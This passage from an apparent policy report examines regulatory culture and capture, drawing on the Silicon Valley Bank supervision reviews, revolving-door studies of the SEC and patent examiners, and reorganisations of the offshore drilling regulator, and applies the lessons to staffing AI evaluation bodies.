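These raw scores are poor evidence that appointees manage badly, because nobody assigns programmes to managers at random. Appointees ran bigger programmes, which may be harder to manage. After Lewis controlled for budget, programme type and several other features, appointees' programmes scored 5 to 6 points lower.

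Harder programmes might still have gone to appointees in ways that Lewis's controls missed. He checked for this with instrumental variables, a method that tries to isolate differences in who runs a programme that are unrelated to its difficulty. He found no statistical reason to reject his main estimate, but such checks can easily miss a moderate bias. He also considered whether Republican appointees wanted some programmes to fail. If so, the gap should have shrunk when he excluded programmes created when Democrats controlled both Congress and the presidency, but it grew.

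Experience in the bureau and time in the post seem to explain most of the gap. Chiefs who had worked in the bureau before scored 4 to 6 points higher, and an extra 10 months in the post added 2 to 2.5 points, though later months added less. For Senate-confirmed appointees, multiplying these estimates by the differences in the table gives roughly 2 points for bureau experience and at most 4 or 5 for time in the post. The estimates were smaller and less certain when Lewis compared chiefs only within the same department.

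The Heritage Foundation has defended the large number of political appointees against critics who want fewer. Supporters argue that appointees bring energy and make agencies follow the wishes of elected leaders, but PART hardly measured this. Chiefs who had worked in Congress or the White House did score 13 to 15 points higher on purpose and design, though not on the total. Only about 7 per cent of the programmes were regulatory, so the study provides little evidence about regulators.

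### The supervision of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served mainly technology and life-science companies. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and invested much of its customers' money in long-term securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. Most of its deposits were too large for government insurance to cover in full, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew more than $40 billion, and California's regulator closed the bank the next day.

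The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco supervised Silicon Valley Bank on behalf of the Federal Reserve Board. Michael Barr, the Board's vice chair for supervision, published a review of that supervision in April 2023. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* lists 31 supervisory findings that the bank had not resolved when it failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. The supervisors had noticed many of the problems but were slow to act on them.

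In May 2021, Federal Reserve supervisors rated Silicon Valley Bank's management satisfactory. A larger team then took over because the bank had grown. That November, the team reported six faults in how the bank managed liquidity, its ability to pay customers who want their money back. The team considered lowering the management rating, but hesitated to do so within seven months of a satisfactory one. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, Board staff let the team postpone the rating while it gathered more support for a downgrade. The team lowered the rating in August 2022. Staff then spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have required the bank to fix its management, but the bank failed before they delivered it.

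Barr's team attributed the slowness partly to a change of tone under Randal Quarles, who was vice chair for supervision from 2017 to October 2021. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks, meet a higher standard of proof and show due process before acting. American Banker's *For Fed supervision, cultural shortcomings are nothing new* reports that no formal policy required this, but staff felt that expectations had changed.

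A change of tone could delay action without anyone ordering a delay. Suppose an examiner thinks a bank will fail with probability *p* unless she demands changes. If she demands them and the bank was sound, complaints and internal reviews do her harm *a*. If she waits and the bank fails, her share of the blame does her harm *b*. She does better by acting when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*a*, or equivalently when *p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*).

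| What the head does | Cost of a mistaken demand (*a*) | Cost of waiting too long (*b*) | She acts when the chance of failure exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with banks that complain | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Defends reasonable mistakes | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Also demands written reasons for waiting | 1 | 4 | 20% |

The numbers are invented, but the economist Amit Seru makes the same argument about bank supervisors in *الذكاء الاصطناعي وتحسين الرقابة على المصارف*. A supervisor who acts and turns out to be wrong faces criticism from politicians and bankers, while a problem she leaves alone may go away or surface years later, when it is hard to hold anyone responsible. He recommends protecting supervisors who make reasonable mistakes and requiring those who wait to explain why.

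### How much was the change of tone to blame?

Barr's evidence about the change of tone came largely from interviews with staff who had failed to stop the collapse and had a motive to blame their former leaders. Barr also had an interest in the answer, because much of the delay happened after he took office in July 2022. His team had less than seven weeks for the review, and the Federal Reserve (2023) acknowledged in the preface that longer work could lead to different conclusions. The review describes the root cause of the delays as "difficult to ascertain". San Francisco staff usually sought agreement from Board staff before changing a rating, which the review mentions as a simpler possible cause.

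Critics soon noticed that the evidence was thin. Bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* called the conclusions about weakened supervisors the review's most interesting but also its vaguest. In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness argued that it was a mistake to blame former leaders, because supervisors had focused on banks' internal processes instead of their serious risks. That September, the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that the supervisory approach had not kept up with the bank's changing risks. A law firm's comparison, Law360's *A Tale Of 2 SVB Reports* (2023), contrasts the inspector general's finding with Barr's emphasis on a less assertive culture.

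Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, commissioned another review from the Starling Advisory Group and announced its preliminary findings in September 2026. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reports Starling's conclusion that staff knew or should have known about the main weaknesses by March 2022. Starling attributed the delay in acting partly to a longstanding "culture of risk aversion", in which some staff thought it safer not to act unless they were certain, and partly to confusion about who could decide. According to Bowman, neither the 2018 changes to banking rules nor any directive from Quarles caused the delays.

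Starling's neutrality is also open to question. Quarles had done work for the firm, according to American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*. A letter to Bowman published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) notes that Quarles had chaired a Starling report on supervision that April. The Federal Reserve had not released the full review when Bowman described it. In October she said that none of the 54 matters supervisors had raised with the bank since 2019 addressed its core interest-rate and liquidity risks, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. This is hard to reconcile with the six liquidity findings of November 2021, unless she did not count findings about how the bank managed its liquidity risk as addressing the risk itself.

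Quarles left office a month before those findings, but he may still have contributed to the delay, because a leader can encourage habits without issuing a directive, and those habits can continue after the leader leaves. At the EEOC, though, the number of lawsuits recovered as soon as Connolly left. This may be because Connolly blocked lawsuits his staff still wanted to bring, while supervisors under Quarles learned to doubt their own evidence. Alternatively, the supervisors may already have been cautious before Quarles arrived, as Starling's finding implies. Comparing how quickly supervisors escalated similar problems before, during and after his term would help to decide between these explanations.

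Both reviews found that supervisors waited too long. To let examiners raise concerns without fear of reprisal, Bowman has since required them to send monthly reports to senior supervisors, according to Yeni Şafak's *Fed vice chair blames 'culture of risk aversion' for SVB collapse*. Seru doubts her reforms will fix the incentive to wait.

### What a founder leaves behind

In Schein's account, founders tend to hire people who think as they do, and those people teach the next recruits. A later head can drop a performance target quickly, but she inherits staff who were chosen and trained under someone else. Those staff may treat the founder's early decisions, such as which tests to run or how to respond to the first company that refused to cooperate, as the way the job is done.

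Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme from 1949 to 1982 and personally interviewed the officers who wanted to join it. He also had unusual control over reactor design and training, so few regulators could copy him fully. Rickover's successors serve eight-year terms and have kept up the interviews. The EU AI Office's safety unit, by contrast, had no permanent head for its first year and a half.

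A founder may also have influence without holding the top post, as Harvey Wiley, the government chemist behind the 1906 drug law, did. Carrigan and Poole note that career managers like him have more opportunity than political appointees to pursue their own priorities instead of the politicians'.

An agency can still lose what its founder built if the staff leave. In a formal model that Charles Cameron helped develop, policies the president imposes discourage officials who care about policy, and moderates are the most likely to quit. Officials with extreme views may stay to wait for the next president, and people who do little work may also stay. A later head who reverses the policies cannot easily bring back the people who left.

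### Experts, lawyers and career officials as heads

A leader with technical expertise can judge whether a developer's test results support its claims, and may attract other specialists. Lewis found no advantage for bureau chiefs with doctorates, but a doctorate need not be in the agency's field, and many of the programmes he studied were not technical. An expert from a frontier developer may also bring the industry's assumptions.

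A lawyer who heads an agency knows what evidence will survive a court challenge, which matters most where the agency acts mainly through lawsuits and fines. But she may ask for courtroom proof before letting staff raise a concern, much as the Federal Reserve's supervisors described. Lewis did not compare lawyers with other agency heads, so the case for or against appointing them rests on examples.

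Career officials have the best record in the PART studies, but their advantage came from knowing the bureau they ran, which nobody in a new AI regulator can yet do. Experience in another federal department made no significant difference to the scores. Lewis's estimate that a chief keeps improving for seven to ten years in the post is more useful for a new body. No AI safety institute has existed that long, and the first director of the American one left after about a year.

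## Staff careers, expertise and speaking up

Even a long-serving head of a regulator sees only a fraction of its decisions. Inspectors, examiners and lawyers make the rest. Many of them used to work in the industry, hope to work there later, or could earn much more there.

### Three channels of cultural capture

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the legal scholar James Kwak (2014) uses cultural capture to help explain why American bank regulators were so accommodating before the 2008 financial crisis. He argues that officials more readily accept a view when it comes from people they see as part of their own group, people they look up to, or people they know. He calls these channels identity, status and relationships.

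Being put in a group affects whom people trust, even if the group is arbitrary. In one experiment that Kwak cites, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own randomly assigned platoon more than other trainees. Bank examiners often work inside the bank they supervise, which gives them a stronger reason to identify with it. In 2010, staff setting up the new US consumer finance bureau visited a large bank, where an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," and explained that they worked for the bank's regulator.

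Status can affect people's behaviour even when it is irrelevant. In a bargaining experiment, people offered more money to players labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, though the researchers had in effect assigned the label at random. Before 2008, an examiner who could not follow the mathematics of a bank's risk model still knew that famous economists supported the theory behind it.

Relationships affect how people behave because people care what those around them think. Supermarket cashiers' speed depended on how productive the colleagues sitting behind them were, but only if they often shared shifts with those colleagues. Financial regulators mostly meet people from the industry. Early in 2011 the head of the US derivatives regulator said that over 90 per cent of his agency's 475 meetings in the previous five months were probably with large institutions or corporations.

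### Capture or honest agreement?

An official may side with a bank because they find its argument convincing. Free-market theories of finance had serious academic support before the crisis, and a reasonable policy can still turn out badly. Kwak conceded in a later blog post, *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), that he could not solve this problem, since every regulatory decision has several possible causes.

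An article in ProMarket found that enforcement lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rarely came from, or left for, the law firms that sue companies on behalf of shareholders. Such career patterns suggest whose outlook the lawyers are likely to share, but do not show that this outlook changed any of their decisions.

A regulator could test for capture by giving its staff copies of the same safety report, some bearing the name of an admired company and others the name of an unknown one. More approvals for the admired company would not prove capture, because a company's record is real evidence about its products, so every copy should also contain the same planted fault. If staff missed the fault in 30 per cent of the admired company's reports and 10 per cent of the others, honest agreement with the company would explain the gap poorly, though some of it might come from a sensible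 decision to spend less time on companies with good records.

### The revolving door

Officials who expect to join the industry may go easy on companies to please a future employer. Or they may be tougher than their colleagues, because winning a difficult case is the best way to show their skill.

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested both predictions on 336 SEC lawyers. These lawyers had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting, filed between 1990 and 2007, and 31 per cent of them later left for private law firms. The researchers judged toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether a criminal case ran alongside, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

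SEC lawyers who later joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the agency had been tougher enforcers. Moving from the middle of the scale of firm specialisation to the 75th percentile was associated with 28 per cent higher damages and a rise of about 7 per cent in the likelihood of each of two other enforcement outcomes. This may be because better lawyers win more and get better jobs, although the result held after controlling for education and experience. However, on some measures, enforcement was weaker among lawyers based in Washington and among those who joined firms with many former SEC staff.

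*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found the opposite pattern at the US patent office. The study linked over a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. Examiners who left for a law firm had granted it 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents than they granted other firms. The patents granted to future employers also received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations, which suggests that examiners were approving weaker inventions for those firms.

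Several findings make it less likely that these examiners just liked certain firms, and so both approved their applications and went to work for them. Examiners were also lenient towards other firms in their future employer's postal district, which might have hired them too. The leniency was greater in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Examiners who later left the patent office favoured firms near their old universities, while those who stayed did not.

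The two studies can both be right. deHaan and colleagues compared lawyers who left the SEC with lawyers who stayed, so their comparison could miss a lawyer who was tough on average but spared one favoured firm. Their data also cover only cases in which the SEC sued, so they miss any favour that consisted of not suing. Tabakovic and Wollmann, by contrast, could see how the same examiner treated different firms.

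The jobs also differ in who sees the work. An SEC lawyer's future employers can watch her win in court, and a defence firm may get more work when the SEC is aggressive. A patent examiner's refusal annoys the firm that filed the application, but hardly anyone else notices. Supervisors must sign off junior examiners' decisions, but they are busy and usually do. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on the SEC's own revolving door inconclusive.

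An AI evaluator's work looks more like the patent examiner's, since much of it is technical judgement that outsiders never see. Checking for the same bias would be hard, because a study needs about 330 decisions in each group to reliably detect a difference between approval rates of 65 and 75 per cent. An institute that assessed 30 models a year would take 22 years to reach the total of 660, so planted faults are probably a more practical test.

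### Assessing a regulator's culture

Nuclear regulators have tried to define what a good regulatory culture looks like. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Safety Culture of an Effective Nuclear Regulatory Body* (2016) sets out five principles:

- Leaders at every level demonstrate that safety comes first.
- All staff are personally accountable for behaviour that sets the standard for safety.
- The culture promotes safety, cooperation and open communication.
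- Staff work systematically and consider safety as a whole.
- The organisation keeps learning and assesses itself.

The agency reasons that a regulator's culture affects the culture of the companies it oversees. For example, an inspector who looks only at paperwork gives a plant a reason to focus on paperwork. But senior regulators drew up these principles from discussion and existing guidance, not by comparing good and bad regulators, and almost any agency could claim to follow them. The agency itself says that assessment methods and indicators need more work.

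After the 737 MAX crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) commissioned the research organisation MITRE to survey staff in its Aviation Safety division between October 2019 and February 2020. About a quarter of the 7,100 staff replied, according to FlightGlobal, and MITRE also held focus groups and interviewed 17 executives and labour leaders. Only 39 per cent of respondents thought industry had an appropriate level of influence on safety decisions, according to Bloomberg News' *FAA safety specialists say agency managers have pro-Boeing bias* (2020).

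The low response rate leaves much doubt about how many staff in the safety division were content with industry's level of influence. Roughly 1,080 people answered the survey without endorsing it, so even if everyone who did not reply was content, more than a thousand staff, or 15 per cent of the division, were not. The share could be as high as 90 per cent if none of those who did not reply were content. Unhappy staff may have been more likely to answer, and frightened staff less likely.

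The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2022) reproduces some of the FAA staff's comments from press reports. Staff said that companies complained to senior managers or Congress about employees who got in their way, and one compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". But the same report also cites a 2018 National Academies study that criticised the FAA for inclining towards zero risk and impeding innovation. Both descriptions could be accurate if the agency was strict with newcomers and deferential to the largest manufacturer it regulates.

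In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. He interviewed about two dozen of its staff and reported that they deferred too much to banks, feared contradicting their superiors, and weakened their findings in search of consensus. One person told him that capture had set in within three weeks of starting the job. He recommended hiring people who would speak up. Beim's interviewees knew how the crisis had turned out, and he had no other regulator for comparison. But his account shows how staff could weaken a worrying finding as it moved up the hierarchy, which would be hard to learn from a questionnaire.

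### Why channels for dissent fail

The New York Fed hired more specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank lacked an adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed, and the New York Fed fired her after seven months. Segarra said she was fired for refusing to change her finding, while the New York Fed said it was because of her performance. A judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2014 on legal grounds. Even without knowing who was right, her former colleagues could see that an examiner who stood by her finding had lost her job.

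A dissent channel is supposed to prevent this by letting an employee take a technical objection to someone outside her chain of command, who has it checked and replies to her. The FAA created one after the MITRE survey. The agency's head, Steve Dickson, called it "completely unacceptable" that some staff doubted whether managers took their safety concerns seriously, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. Reports made through the channel are confidential, and the agency may not punish staff for admitting their own lapses or criticising its policies.

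By January 2022 the channel had received about 400 reports. The National Academies estimated that this would represent 6 per cent of the workforce if each report came from a different person. Staff may have used the channel because they trusted it, or because they did not trust their own managers.

Confidentiality protects people less in a small team, where colleagues can often tell from an objection who wrote it. Rules against retaliation work best against dismissal and formal discipline. A manager can still give the objector duller work or pass her over for promotion, and she will struggle to prove why. Staff who have been through repeated reorganisations may be even less likely to speak up.

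One way round this is to make disagreement routine. If each evaluator has to record a verdict before the team meets, nobody has to volunteer to object. Kwak suggests appointing an official devil's advocate, which also makes objecting part of somebody's job. An agency could also check, after five years, whether people who dissented had been promoted as often as similar colleagues. If they hadn't, new staff would have good reason to avoid the dissent channel, whatever the official policy.

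### The market for AI evaluators

Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most when officials resemble the people they regulate and know them socially, when the industry has high status and an appealing purpose, and when the issues are technically complex. AI evaluation seems to meet all these conditions. Few companies build the most capable models, so experienced candidates often come from those companies. Governments also pay far less than leading developers, as the EU AI Office's hiring troubles showed. Once hired, evaluators still depend on developers for access to their models and internal test results.

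Recruits from industry are not necessarily lenient. In a smaller sample, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and other SEC lawyers. Industry recruits also know where to look for problems, although confidentiality agreements may stop them from sharing what they know. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. It dropped the practice after press reports. An evaluator may face similar limits if her institute has promised a developer that it will keep test results confidential.

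Most of the evidence of capture in AI policy from 2025 and 2026 concerns lobbying and senior appointments. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. That November, The New York Times reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, still had stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman denied any conflict of interest. Birhane and colleagues analysed news reports, which also cover mainly what journalists could see. None of this shows whether evaluators with ties to a developer judge its models more leniently.

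Being tough on developers can help or hurt an evaluator's job prospects, depending partly on who learns about it. In the invented example below, each developer starts with a 10 per cent chance of offering her a job. Reporting a serious fault lowers that chance to 2 per cent at the company she tested. If the report is public and carries her name, it also raises the chance to 15 per cent at every other developer.

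| Expected number of job offers | She overlooks the fault | Confidential report | Public report with her name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five developers hiring | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Two developers hiring | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

An evaluator with five possible employers does better in her career by reporting a fault if her report will be published, but with only two she does better by overlooking it, even if the report would be public. Government institutes, universities and independent testing organisations that hire evaluators therefore help even evaluators who never work for them, because they increase the number of possible employers.

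Private evaluators have a similar problem with their clients. Stein and colleagues advise evaluators to disclose their clients and funding, and to develop their tests on open models, which anyone can download, before applying them to closed ones. This would let evaluators build expertise without a developer's permission. Davies and Smakman (2024), in *New rules?*, studied British regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions, and concluded that regulators and independent bodies should lead the development of tests and metrics. Evaluators who learn by using a developer's own tests may also adopt the developer's view of which risks matter.

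### Cooling-off periods

Cooling-off periods, which restrict what officials may do for a set time after they leave, can be fairly weak. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former head of enforcement, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could not appear before the SEC on behalf of the firm's clients for a year. But he could still advise his new colleagues behind the scenes, according to *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*, by the watchdog group POGO.

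A complete ban on working for developers would be harder to evade but would also deter the people an AI regulator most needs. Tabakovic and Wollmann give this as a reason not to treat their results as an argument for restrictions, and add that the prospect of a better job may make officials work harder. A narrower rule, like Japan's against nuclear regulators returning to the ministry that promotes nuclear power, restricts staff less because it leaves other careers open, whereas a ban on working for developers might rule out most of an AI evaluator's potential employers.

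Paying people while they wait to start a new job would help somewhat. Suppose an institute has 40 evaluators who each earn £100,000 a year, and ten leave every year. Six months' paid leave for those ten would cost £500,000, an eighth of its salary bill. An evaluator offered £500,000 a year elsewhere would still lose £200,000 by waiting.

Taking evaluators off a developer's cases as soon as they discuss a job with it would be cheaper and would deal with the most obvious conflicts. But patent examiners were also lenient towards firms that merely might have hired them, so some of the bias probably begins before any such conversation. A second evaluator could repeat a random sample of assessments without seeing the first verdict. She would need enough time, and credit for the faults she finds, or her check could become as automatic as the patent supervisors' signatures.

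## Renaming, splitting and merging agencies

A government that has lost confidence in a regulator can replace its head, change its rules or give it more money. Governments often do several of these at once and call the result a new agency. They can announce these changes quickly, but only some of the changes affect what inspectors do on site visits.

### What each part of a reorganisation can alter

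Renaming an agency is no reason to expect its inspectors to write more violation notices. An inspector who ticked "resolved on site" beside an overdue valve would still have the same manager, use the same form and deal with the same plant operators. The new name could matter later if it changes who applies for jobs or what companies expect from a visit. Other parts of a reorganisation affect inspectors more directly.

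| What changes | What it could alter | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Outsiders' expectations, and perhaps who applies | The rewards and habits of present staff |
| Head | Whom managers promote and which cases they back | Legal powers, and most of the staff |
| Statute | What companies must do and what the agency may punish | Whether staff use the power |
| Budget | How many sites staff visit and how long they stay | What staff consider a good inspection |
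| Staff | The assumptions people bring with them | The rewards that newcomers then meet |
| Procedures | Particular decisions, such as when to write a notice | Anything the procedure doesn't cover |
| Location | Who stays, and whom staff meet every day | The agency's legal duties |

Changing procedures is probably the easiest way to change how an inspector works. If she had to explain each informal fix on a form, and a supervisor read a sample of the forms every month, her daily work would change whatever the agency was called. Moving an agency's offices is riskier. In 2020 the US Bureau of Land Management moved its headquarters from Washington to Colorado and ordered several hundred other posts out of the capital. According to the Interior Department, 41 of the 328 people affected moved and 287 left or retired. The bureau lost much of its experience, even though its name and statute stayed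 the same.

Splitting an agency changes which people share a boss. A split should matter most where two jobs compete for the same official's time, or where one manager has to choose between them. If different offices already do the two jobs and share only senior management, a split mainly changes the organisation chart. Likewise, a merger could leave inspectors' work unchanged, or it could put them under a manager who has production targets to meet.

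A reorganisation usually combines several of these changes, so it is hard to tell afterwards which one worked. It is easier to tell when the changes happen months apart, as they did at the American offshore drilling regulator.

### What repeated reform does to staff

Some agencies hardly finish one reorganisation before the next begins. In Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, the government that took office in 2014 announced mergers for 32 public organisations, and its successor announced major reforms for 19 in 2019. Kleizen (2020) reports in *Legacies of the past* that one department had been through two mergers in four years and was about to begin a third.

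Kleizen belonged to a group at the University of Antwerp that studied how repeated reforms affect an organisation. The group drew on threat-rigidity theory, which Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton set out in 1981. According to this theory, people who feel threatened fall back on familiar habits. Managers centralise decisions, tighten procedures and tolerate less dissent, while their staff avoid drawing attention to themselves. These reactions should fade after a single reform, but if another reform begins before they do, they may accumulate and become part of the organisation's culture.

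To test this, the researchers linked surveys of staff at Flemish and Norwegian agencies to databases of each agency's past structural reforms, such as mergers, transfers of tasks and moves to another ministry.

The study most relevant to safety examines defensive silence, the psychologists' term for keeping quiet for fear of the consequences. Kleizen's example is the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003 after foam struck its wing at launch. Engineers had long known such strikes could be dangerous but had become reluctant to argue with managers who disagreed.

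The survey covered 1,077 civil servants at 41 Norwegian central agencies in 2006 and 2016. Staff at agencies that had been through more reforms were more likely to report that, in the past year, they had failed to raise a problem because they expected a dispute. They were also more likely to report that they had put aside a proposal in that time because it was controversial. Both results held after controls that included age, position and the agency's function, and they stayed the same when the researchers excluded name changes from the count of reforms.

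The effect was small, at an estimated 0.04 points of silence per extra reform on an index that averages 3.9. That is about 1 per cent of the average, although Kleizen describes it as a 4 per cent increase. The agencies in the 2016 sample had been through 3.3 reforms on average, which would add up to 0.13 points. About 93 per cent of the variation in silence was between individuals and 7 per cent was between agencies and survey years. In another model, a reform's weight fell with the square of its age. A reform in the survey year was associated with a change of 0.18 points, and one four years earlier with a sixteenth of that, but this model's estimate was less certain.

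*More reforms, less innovation?* (Wynen, Verhoest and Kleizen, 2017) found that Flemish organisations with heavier reform histories scored lower on openness to new ideas. The scores came from a 2013 survey in which the heads of 45 organisations rated their own organisation on innovation, risk-taking, willingness to experiment and creativity.

The study's main measure of reform history reflects repetition less than it seems to, because it gives much more weight to large, recent reforms. It scores each reform's strength from 1 to 3, divides that by the number of years since the reform, and squares the result. A major reform two years before the survey therefore counts as (3/2)², or 2.25, while a minor one ten years before counts as (1/10)², or 0.01. An organisation with one large recent merger can easily score higher than one that has been through a dozen small changes. A plain count of reforms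 gave similar results, which makes this less of a concern. However, only one chief executive answered for each organisation, and one worn out by a merger may describe the organisation as less creative than it is.

It is also unclear whether a safety regulator should want a high score. An inspector should not take risks with a pressure vessel, but a regulator of a fast-changing technology needs people who will devise a new test when the old one stops finding faults. They would be less likely to do so in a culture that discourages experiments.

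Frequent reform may also weaken an agency's independence. In one study, Norwegian staff gave more weight to signals from ministers and ministries if their agencies had been reformed more often. In another, Flemish senior managers whose organisations had been through more reform felt they had less freedom over policy. Kleizen points out that this could undermine bodies such as inspectorates, which governments separated from ministries so that they would decide impartially. A minister who reorganises a regulator every few years may make its staff more attentive to his wishes without dismissing anyone or giving any instructions.

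All these results come from what people reported about themselves or their organisations. Absence from work is harder to misreport. Wynen, Verhoest and Kleizen's *Are public organizations suffering from repetitive change injury?* follows the same organisations over time and compares their absence rates with the reforms they had been through. The University of Antwerp lists higher absence among the harmful effects its researchers have found. People miss work for many reasons, though, so absence rates are a better measure of strain than of the quality of inspections.

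How a reform comes about also seems to matter. Kleizen interviewed 15 senior managers of Belgian public organisations. Five described politicians imposing a radical change that conflicted with what the organisation was already doing, and they were markedly more frustrated than the others. One had been revising the organisation's services with broad staff support when politicians announced a merger. Two years after the merger, employees still identified with their former organisations. Managers who had helped to design an equally radical reform spoke of it far more warmly.

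### Are troubled agencies simply reformed more often?

The problems that these studies link to reorganisation may have existed beforehand. Governments reorganise agencies that are performing badly, and staff in those agencies may already be quiet, cautious and often off sick.

Comparing reorganised agencies with the rest can be misleading if governments are more likely to reorganise troubled agencies. In an invented example, 20 of 100 equally large agencies are troubled. In those 20, 40 per cent of staff keep quiet about problems, compared with 10 per cent in the others. The government reorganises 60 per cent of the troubled agencies and 20 per cent of the others, which does not change how many staff keep quiet. The reorganised group then consists of 12 troubled agencies and 16 others, and 23 per cent of its staff keep quiet, compared with 13 per cent in the group left alone. A researcher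 who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that reorganisation makes staff keep quiet.

There is evidence that this kind of selection happens. In *A reputational perspective on structural reforms*, Boon, Wynen and colleagues (2024) used a language model to classify news coverage of 14 Flemish agencies between 2000 and 2015 by whether it credited them with good outcomes or blamed them for bad ones. The likelihood of reorganisation rose with bad press up to a point, then fell. Good press gave no measurable protection. The evidence is limited, since the study covers few agencies and bad press does not necessarily mean bad work.

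Reputation could also affect staff directly. Boon, Wynen and Verhoest (2023) found that American agencies with turbulent reputations became more rigid, even when the news about them was neutral or improving. A wave of publicity might therefore cause both the reorganisation and the caution that the other studies attribute to the reorganisation.

Kleizen accepts that the silence study cannot rule out reverse causation, because it surveyed different people at two dates ten years apart. The absence study is stronger because it followed the same organisations, which makes it possible to control for lasting differences between them. It would still struggle to separate the effect of a reform from that of a crisis that raised absence and prompted the reform in the same year. A stronger test would use reforms unrelated to an agency's performance, such as a change in the number of ministries after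 an election. Until someone runs such a test, the Antwerp results give good reason to consider the harm another reorganisation could do, but they are a weak basis for estimating how large it would be.

### The Minerals Management Service

The US Interior Department has reorganised its offshore drilling regulator repeatedly, once after one of the worst oil spills in history. Interior Secretary James Watt created the Minerals Management Service by departmental order in 1982, after a commission found that poor accounting was losing the government oil and gas royalties. The agency leased the seabed to oil companies, regulated the safety of their drilling, and collected the payments they owed for oil and gas from federal and Native American land. In 2008 it collected about $23 billion.

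Two gift scandals damaged the reputation of the Minerals Management Service. In September 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported on a Colorado office that collected some royalties as oil and gas, which it then sold. Nearly a third of the office's staff had accepted gifts from oil companies, and two of them had done so on at least 135 occasions. Some had used illegal drugs or had sexual relationships with company employees.

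The second report, in May 2010, was about safety inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana. Some had accepted meals, hunting and fishing trips, and tickets to a college football game from companies they oversaw. One inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there. The district manager told investigators, "Obviously, we're all oil industry," and said that most inspectors had worked on the same platforms and grown up in the same towns as the people they inspected.

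The inspector general also noted that the gifts had largely stopped after January 2007, when the agency dismissed a senior supervisor in New Orleans for accepting some. This visible punishment seems to have changed the habit three years before the agency was restructured, but it did less about the shared background that had made the gifts seem normal.

On 20 April 2010, a blowout at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and killed eleven workers. Oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The crew had misread a negative-pressure test, which checks whether a sealed well is leaking. No federal rule required this test or explained how to do it. The federal regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had approved BP's plan for temporarily sealing the well the same day BP submitted it.

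A commission appointed by President Barack Obama blamed the companies for the blowout, but also found that the agency had lacked the money and expertise to keep up as drilling moved into deeper water. The agency had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf.

### A new name, then a split

In May 2010, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would split the agency because its missions conflicted. The split took more than a year to carry out.

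| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June 2010 | The agency becomes the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement. Michael Bromwich, a former prosecutor and inspector general, takes over and sets up an internal investigations unit. |
| August 2010 | Inspectors must stand aside from companies that recently employed them, or where relatives or close friends work. |
| October 2010 | Revenue collection moves to a separate office. New rules cover well design, cementing and testing, and require every operator to run a safety management programme. |
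| October 2011 | The rest splits in two. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management leases the seabed, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement regulates drilling. |
| December 2011 | Congress raises the target for inspection fees to about $62 million a year, from $10 million in 2010. |

Most of the changes that an inspector would have noticed came before October 2011, while one agency still handled both leasing and safety. Inspectors had more to check under the new rules, including the negative-pressure test. Under the ethics policy, they had to stay away from certain platforms, and the investigations unit made it more likely that anyone who ignored the policy would be caught. None of these changes required a split or a new name. They also can't be attributed to the new name, because the agency got a new head and came under intense pressure from Congress and the public in the same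 weeks.

The extra money took longer to have an effect, because experienced people could earn more at the companies. By 2015 the safety bureau had more than 90 inspectors, up from 55, but a bureau also needs engineers to judge the design of wells.

There has been no comparable blowout in American waters since. This is weak evidence that the new arrangements work, because the old arrangements and their predecessors had gone 41 years without a disaster on anything like this scale, the previous one being off Santa Barbara, California, in 1969.

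### What the auditors found in 2016 and 2017

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the safety bureau's management. It had put the government's management of oil and gas on its list of high-risk programmes in 2011, partly because the reorganisation would take resources and attention away from daily oversight.

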